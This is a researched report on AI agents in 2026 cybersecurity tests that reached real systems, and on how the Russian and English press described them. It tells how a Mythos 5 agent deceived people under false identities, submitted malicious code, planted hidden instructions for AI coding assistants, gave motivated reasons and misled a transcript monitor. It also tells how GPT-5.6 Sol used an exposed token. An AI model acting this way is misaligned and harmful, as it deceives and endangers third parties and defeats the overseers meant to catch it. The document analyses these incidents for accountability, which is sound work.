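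Other tests suggest that Mythos 5's answers were not entirely candid. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it conceded a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the concession, and it stopped or cut back its plans only 7% of the time. Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the tools' output described the surroundings as real. The tools' output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

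Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It would have respected a refusal, but it hardly ever considered whether it needed permission, raising the question 1.5% of the time in reruns of the key moments. When interrupted, it said in 89% of answers that it was dealing with a real company, and in 75% that it had permission. More proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate of further activity from about 69% to 23%, most of it just reading, and a direct instruction from the operator stopped it completely.

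Anthropic's best reason for optimism in July was that the research model had stopped its attack. When researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company's name, it ended the attack within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It might have stopped later in the others, but the stop that Anthropic had presented as a sign of progress looks largely like luck, as Anthropic acknowledges in the assessment.

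In another replay, researchers told the same model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and it abandoned the exercise every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This result and Opus 4.6's eight attempts to quit strongly support part of the operational explanation. Two of the four break-ins began with an unavailable target and no working way to quit, and a better-built test would probably have prevented both.

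### How much of the July judgement survives

Anthropic withdrew the central claim of its July judgement. It wrote that it had been too definite about what Claude believed, since its only evidence was Claude's own statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, roughly the two problems it had named on 31 August, and calls the behaviour more severe than any similar behaviour it had previously reported. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes the change accurately in its title.

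The open connection was an operational failure, and Anthropic is surely right that sealed environments would have prevented all four break-ins. But the models' behaviour mattered too. Anthropic put different models in the same situation, at the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, the lowest rate of the nine Claude models compared. Opus 4.8 held back in about 80%, and two newer models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, did so every time. The setup was identical, so the difference has to come from the models.

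Newer models did not always behave better. At the point where the research model had started attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back. In fresh simulations of a broken capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, its successor. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use.

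One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. With the model's reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about half. According to tests Anthropic ran for the assessment, the filters on its public products would have blocked all three of the July incidents, though Casar's objection still applies until outsiders can repeat those tests.

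Anthropic found no sign that any of the four pursued a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to conceal what it had done. In that respect the incidents were much less alarming than the one at OpenAI, where hundreds of agents coordinated and some falsified records. METR has an agreement to investigate all four, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which will provide an independent check on Anthropic's findings.

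A decision Anthropic made before releasing Mythos 5 partly explains the model's behaviour. The company had trained two versions, one of which had practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there were weak signs that the impossible tasks made a model lazy. Anthropic released the version trained without them. It now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 worse than its later models, though it has not found a single root cause.

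## The UK AI Security Institute's cases of early August 2026

On 4 August 2026, five days after Anthropic's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted outside the limits of one of its hacking tests. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI found no completed break-in at a company. The same day, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which one of its models broke into a real website.

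AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Its mission is to give governments evidence about the safety of the most advanced AI models. It has been building a testing team since November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The major developers give it access to their models under voluntary agreements, so it can compare rival companies' models on the same test.

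### The task and its limits

The exercise took place on two cyber ranges, simulated networks built to resemble real ones. AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total to compare a new range with an older one. OpenAI (2026) describes the task as a capture-the-flag exercise in which the agent had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag.

This environment was meant to be online, unlike those in the Hugging Face and Claude incidents. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. AISI intended everything outside the simulated network to be off limits as a target, but it never told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet.

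According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the intended scope in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, and took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI counted no unsanctioned actions by the other five models. Most of the 19 actions came from one long campaign by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

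### The agent that invented identities

The Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words connected with its exercise, found a real open-source project on GitHub, and wrongly concluded that the project was part of the exercise. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) names the project as myNetwork and gives one reason for the mistake: the developer's email address used a domain the agent had already seen in records inside the simulated network.

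The agent chose a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that the real target is expected to install later. It opened a GitHub account and proposed a change to myNetwork that contained malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code and publicly warned the project's maintainer not to accept it.

The agent edited its proposal to look harmless, told Demir that the malicious part was an accidental leftover, and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. According to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the first account to thank the second for its verification.

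This nearly worked on Demir, who told Reuters he had begun to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in his own sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

The agent also emailed two developers under invented names, sending messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run its code. The developers weren't supposed to realise they were helping with an attack.

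### Attempts and completed break-ins

The main cases fall into six kinds of action. In all of them, the agents had the same assigned task and crossed the same boundary, from the simulated network to real people and services.

| Model | What the agent did | Who or what it affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Proposed malicious code and vouched for it under a false identity | The maintainer of myNetwork | The maintainer rejected the code |
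| Mythos 5 | Sent deceptive emails and files | Two developers | Failed |
| Mythos 5 | Planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants | The maintainer's assistant and a member of the public | Brief access to that person's isolated test environment |
| Mythos 5 | Left messages and accounts for other agents | GitHub | Later agents found and used them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Used an exposed GitHub access token and opened accounts with network services | GitHub and the network providers | Used the token and registered the accounts, but AISI reported no break-in |
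| GPT-5.6 Sol | Made attack code reachable from the public internet | A public connection service | The setup did not work |

The access token in Sol's case came from another developer's agent, which had left it where anyone could find it. That agent was almost certainly running Mythos 5, the only other model that took unsanctioned actions. Two companies' models were therefore sharing an account, though there is no sign that they had agreed to do so.

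The agent came closest to a successful intrusion when a member of the public, possibly Demir, ran some of its code in a container to see what the code did. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that Mythos 5 briefly had full control inside the container, tried to keep its access and watched for GitHub credentials. It got nothing, and AISI found no evidence that it reached anything outside the container. This was technically a real intrusion, but it doesn't fit CNews's phrase about hacking other companies' IT systems well, because the person already suspected the code and had deliberately isolated it.

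AISI described the most serious attempts as unsuccessful and found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. These cases fit CNews's words about unauthorised actions much better.

OpenAI's post of 4 August does describe a completed break-in, but it happened in a test that Irregular ran. As in the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, the test environment was online by mistake and the fictional target's name matched a real one. An OpenAI model exploited a basic flaw in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate it. OpenAI doesn't identify the site's owner, so the owner may or may not be another "company".

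### Whether the models broke a rule

AISI says the agents misbehaved partly because they were persistent, the task was hard, and nobody was using tools designed to catch an agent leaving the range. AISI had also given some agents on the new range the instructions for the old one, which led them to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Their situation resembled the impossible tasks behind the Hugging Face attack, but the wrong instructions can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent misbehaved even with the correct ones.

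Bruce Schneier thinks the instructions were the problem. AISI published them in full, and after reading them, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes without breaking any rules. He compared the models to a genie that grants a wish as worded and ignores what the person meant.

That describes the written instructions fairly, but it is less convincing as a defence of the Mythos 5 agent, which invented a witness to discredit somebody who had correctly identified its malware. A tester shouldn't have to forbid that explicitly. AISI also had no power to authorise an attack on a stranger's project, even if its instructions didn't rule one out.

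The agent's strongest excuse would be that it sincerely believed these people were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI called the evidence on this mixed. In November, two months after the CNews article, its researchers returned to the question by reconstructing the attack in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Software periodically replaces the record of a long task with a summary so that the model can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let Mythos 5 continue.

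With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 trials. When the researchers asked it directly in the same situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 trials. Information about the victim stopped none of the attacks, but an explicit rule stopped most of them, which supports Schneier's point about the wording.

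Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. When asked directly, it cited the project's file for AI coding assistants in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments that the researchers catalogued pointed towards the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, the term Anthropic had used for its own incidents. They suspect that training had favoured models that reason this way, but this is a hypothesis because they had no access to the training process.

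To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the team also built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which an agent could attack an uninvolved third party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a third party in 60% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The gap resembles the one in the July incident. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra tried to do this in 32% of runs, but it usually stated that the results from its tools were fabricated, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much better at recognising when their behaviour was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

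"Out of control" is therefore a reasonable description of the Mythos 5 agent, as long as it does not imply an escape. AISI had opened the connection on purpose and stopped the agent within an hour of the first alert.

### How AISI and the companies responded

AISI's security staff noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when data started leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all related runs and isolated the machines. According to SC Media, AISI suspended its own staff's access to four models: Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the people they had contacted.

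AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for such access. It also promised to add monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and to check that tasks can be solved in the intended way.

OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August, the day before publication. It promised to review how it and outside testers agree on internet access, reduced safeguards and stopping conditions. Anthropic thanked AISI, confirmed that its model had created the false identities and started an investigation. Anthropic's September assessment left this incident out, but the company later published a separate analysis. AISI is giving METR access to the transcripts for an outside review.

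### What the press made of it

AISI described "unsanctioned" actions and unsuccessful attempts. The Reuters headline, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026), is stronger, since most readers take a breach to mean that somebody got in. The article's first sentence describes an agent creating false identities "to gain unauthorized access to secure systems". The agent was ultimately seeking access, but it created the identities to get its code approved, and the machine it was trying to control was part of the exercise.

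Reuters also reported that the prompt had forbidden what OpenAI's model did on the internet. In its post, OpenAI describes an intended boundary but concedes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their access. Reuters correctly explained that the agents had not escaped from a sandbox. However, it referred to "breaches" at AISI, where the attempts had failed, and described the Irregular test only as a case of agents mistakenly getting online, without mentioning that OpenAI's model had broken into a website.

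Russian outlets picked up the story on 5 August. The business newspaper Vedomosti (2026) ran the headline *Reuters: ИИ Anthropic и OpenAI пытались провести кибератаку во время тестов* ("Reuters: Anthropic and OpenAI AI tried to carry out a cyberattack during tests"). The word "tried" correctly distinguishes an attempt from a break-in. The summary line is less accurate. It describes agents leaving the space intended for testing, but AISI had specifically denied that a model escaped its sandbox.

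The clearest exaggeration is in CNews' *ИИ Claude и ChatGPT притворяются людьми* (2026), whose full headline translates as "Claude and ChatGPT AIs pretend to be people and persuade live users to take part in cyberattacks". AISI attributed the false identities to Mythos 5 alone. Neither of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved posing as a person, and the tested version had its hacking filters switched off, unlike the public ChatGPT. Nobody agreed to take part in anything, although the Russian verb «убеждают» can mean trying to persuade as well as succeeding. The present tense also makes the behaviour sound routine, although it occurred over a few days in a government test.

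English-language editors made the same mistake. In its summary, ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) attributed the false identities to models from "two top tech firms". A journalist who relied on either version could easily have believed that both companies' models had tricked people into helping them hack.

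## What CNews had already reported, and which incidents can be ruled out

If CNews based its 8 September background sentence on its own archive, its earlier articles should show which events it meant. Three articles from August are relevant: the 5 August story about Claude and ChatGPT pretending to be people, *Сенатор США ИТ-компаниям* ("US senator to IT companies") from 11 August, and *ИИ-модели сговаривались устроить побег и заметали за собой следы* ("AI models conspired to stage an escape and covered their tracks") from 27 August.

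| Date | Developers named | Subject | Wording close to the September sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | OpenAI, Anthropic | AISI's hacking tests | «ИИ-модели выходят из-под контроля» ("AI models are getting out of control") |
| 11 August | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Bernie Sanders's letter demanding a pause in AI development | «технологические компании-гиганты» ("giant technology companies") |
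| 27 August | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins at OpenAI itself | «вышедшие из-под контроля» ("having got out of control") |

### The articles of 5 and 27 August

CNews took its 5 August story from РБК (RBC), a Russian business news group. The story described OpenAI and Anthropic as market leaders whose models depart from the permitted scenario to manipulate users and organise break-ins. It already included more than one developer, a test, a loss of control and forbidden actions, which are most of the elements in the September sentence. It also gave the impression that both companies' models were hacking people, although AISI had found no completed break-in at a company.

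CNews reported the completed break-in in its article of 27 August, which it based on a Reuters report about the findings of OpenAI, METR and Redwood. Like the September article about Hinton, it has a three-sentence introduction whose third sentence begins with «Ранее» ("earlier") and gives background. In August, that sentence was about roughly 700 OpenAI bots that had left an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which CNews called a "third-party" platform («стороннюю платформу»). The September sentence reads like a broader version of it, without the names and with several victims instead of one.

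The August article also supports reading "other companies" («других компаний») as companies other than the developer. Under a separate subheading, CNews described two cases on 19 July in which agents broke into the infrastructure "of the company itself" («самой компании»), meaning OpenAI. CNews was therefore already separating what the agents did to their own developer from what they did to an outsider twelve days before the Hinton story.

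CNews had also begun to merge the incidents. In its 27 August article, it wrote that agents had been trying to gain an advantage in tests or widen their freedom of action, and it linked this claim to its 5 August story about the British tests. For a newsroom that treats the Hugging Face and AISI cases as one story, "several technology giants" is a natural summary, even though one company's models carried out the break-in and another company's models were responsible for most of the deception.

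Neither introduction mentions the three organisations that Claude models had entered, the victims that best justify the plural "companies". It is unclear whether CNews covered the July disclosures when OpenAI and Anthropic made them. On 27 August, CNews contrasted the new figure of 700 with earlier reports of a single uncontrolled agent, but it did not say those reports were its own.

### Russian reports from July, and Hinton's interview with CNN

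The phrase «выйти из-под контроля» is ordinary Russian for getting out of control, so its recurrence in CNews's articles is only weak evidence that one was based on another. Other Russian outlets had used it from the start. The radio station Business FM (2026) headlined its story of 22 July *ИИ OpenAI вышел из-под контроля и взломал серверы другой компании* ("OpenAI's AI got out of control and hacked another company's servers"). CNews's wording seven weeks later was nearly the same, but in the plural and with "IT systems" instead of "servers".

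Business FM added that experts did not rule out a staged publicity stunt. That suspicion was reasonable the day after OpenAI's announcement, when the only detailed explanation of the models' behavior came from OpenAI, which would benefit from making them look powerful. It is much less plausible now because Hugging Face's own records have matched OpenAI's on the main events.

A second July story may help explain why some readers think the developers' models hacked one another. In the title of his article on the Russian site Лайфхакер (Lifehacker), Вильтовский (2026) wrote that OpenAI's bots had broken into the system of a "competitor" («конкурента»). OpenAI was a customer of that company, Hugging Face, but a reader who remembers only the headline could easily take "other companies" to mean rival developers.

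Viltovsky also recalled that an experimental Anthropic model had left its test zone earlier in the year and started publishing messages. He was evidently referring to Claude Mythos Preview, but he did not mention that its testers had told it to try to get out. So at least one Russian outlet was describing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models together a week before Anthropic disclosed any break-in.

The pairing became much stronger after that disclosure. On the morning of 31 July, Фещук (2026), in *Передовые модели ИИ Claude самостоятельно взломали системы трех организаций* ("Advanced Claude AI models independently hacked the systems of three organisations"), reported Anthropic's news for Вести.ru and ended by noting that OpenAI's system had earlier hacked another AI company. From that short article, a Russian journalist could have learned of two developers, four victims and a cybersecurity test,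 which is nearly everything needed to write the September sentence.

CNN had already named OpenAI and Anthropic together in a story about Hinton. In early August, Egan's *Godfather of AI* reported that Hinton was alarmed by agents that had recently done real damage after escaping their test environments. Its photo caption said the two companies' models had "hacked into other systems last month". This interview is very probably the source of Prime's story of 6 August, which carried a CNN tag and made the same point about humans finding AI harder to control. At least by CNN's account, Hinton was reacting to real incidents that month.

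CNN's caption wrongly attributes an escape to Anthropic's models as well. The article is still useful evidence of what was in circulation, because a reporter looking up Hinton's recent statements in September could have found the background sentence there almost ready-made, though there is no proof that CNews's reporter did.

### Which companies could be the "several technology giants"

CNews would probably call OpenAI and Anthropic "technology giants", even though they are developers of AI models and not conglomerates like Google or Microsoft. In its article of 11 August, CNews wrote that Sanders was calling on «технологические компании-гиганты» ("giant technology companies") to stop building machines that people cannot control. His letter was addressed to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. In CNews's summary, Sanders argued that even the developers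 were losing control of the technology, and he threatened to act in the Senate if the companies did not stop. The article's introduction mentions no particular incident.

Those are also the three developers with a publicly confirmed break-in by that date. The phrase "several technology giants" is therefore accurate even if it means that each giant's model had hacked somebody, though only two companies would fit that meaning without Meta's incident.

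The writer probably wasn't thinking of Meta's incident. CNews named only OpenAI and Anthropic in its introduction on 5 August, and only OpenAI among developers on the 27th. CNN's caption also mentioned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Sanders article grouped Meta with them as a giant, but it covered a letter about pausing AI development, not a hack. Meta's case may therefore have made the sentence more accurate than the writer knew.

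CNews may have left out the names for a small practical reason. When it mentions Meta, it adds a note that the company is designated extremist in Russia, and writing "several technology giants" avoids the note. But short background sentences often leave out names, so this is only a possibility, and it would not show that Meta was one of the companies meant.

Alibaba is the obvious candidate among Chinese companies because of its ROME agent, but there is no report that ROME hacked another company. Alibaba also doesn't fit CNews's August coverage, which was about American developers.

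This evidence does not show whether Google, Microsoft, xAI or one of the other large Chinese developers had disclosed a comparable incident by 8 September. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are enough to support the sentence. A developer's silence would not show that its models had behaved better, because Anthropic found its own break-ins only by searching old test runs, and a developer that never did the same would have had nothing to announce.

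Models from three developers had reached real systems in Irregular's tests, which makes it somewhat more likely that there were also undisclosed cases. Any other Irregular client using a similar environment could have had the same problem without noticing. But CNews could not have meant incidents that nobody had yet reported.

### Reports published after 8 September

Several later stories resemble the September sentence closely enough to cause confusion, especially for anyone searching for it now. All of them became public too late to be what it refers to, as did the Claude Opus 4.6 incident that Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

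Two of the later stories date from 25 September, more than two weeks too late to be behind the Hinton report. One concerned a leak of images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and the other concerned links that carried encoded information. A reader might reasonably call either one an unauthorised action. But a leak of users' images is a failure to protect data, and hiding information in a link is not in itself a break-in at another company, so neither story could explain the report's reference to hacked companies.

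The third story is harder to separate from the incidents CNews could have known about. *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют десятки тысяч опасных действий ИИ* ("OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of dangerous AI actions"), by Монахова, appeared on the Russian business site RB.ru on 28 September. It summarised an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security specialists were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which AI had behaved in unauthorised ways, including by getting round safeguards and trying to hack websites. The companies had still not made many of the incidents public.

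Монахова's wording, «несанкционированного поведения» ("unauthorised behaviour"), is very close to CNews's «несанкционированные действия» ("unauthorised actions"), and both name the same developers. But CNews could not have been summarising a review that the press described twenty days later. Some of the cases under review may well be ones that OpenAI or Anthropic had disclosed in July and August. If so, CNews could have meant those cases, but it would have known of them from those disclosures.

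The total counts cases of unauthorised behaviour, not hacked companies. The headline says models hacked websites («взламывали сайты»), while the opening paragraph describes attempts to hack them («попытки взлома сайтов»). Anthropic's own wider search had found only four incidents as severe as a break-in, so most of the tens of thousands of cases are probably much milder, at least on Anthropic's side.

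The September review does give a reason to put less weight on the public record as it stood on 8 September. If many incidents were still undisclosed three weeks later, the list available to CNews was incomplete even for the two developers that had disclosed the most. This is another reason not to draw conclusions from the absence of other developers from that list.

### Cathedral's agents at Anthropic

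In October, eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reported that agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, had got into Anthropic's business systems. Of all these events, this one is closest to the mistaken reading of the CNews sentence, in which AI models hack the companies that make AI. The intruders were AI agents, and their target was a leading AI developer, which confirmed a limited intrusion. Someone who remembers both stories could easily confuse them.

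The Cathedral incident can be ruled out because CNews published its article a month before it. The incident also doesn't fit the description "out of control" at all, because people at Cathedral had set the agents to work on Anthropic and the agents were doing that job. The phrase fits the Hugging Face attack fairly well, since OpenAI had given its agents a different task and did not know what they were doing.

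Cathedral is also a startup that was probing someone else's security, whereas CNews wrote of technology giants whose own models were being tested. Only the word "unauthorised" in CNews's sentence might apply. Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws within set limits, and Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. That dispute is about what the people at Cathedral were allowed to do, while CNews was describing models that did things their testers had not asked for.
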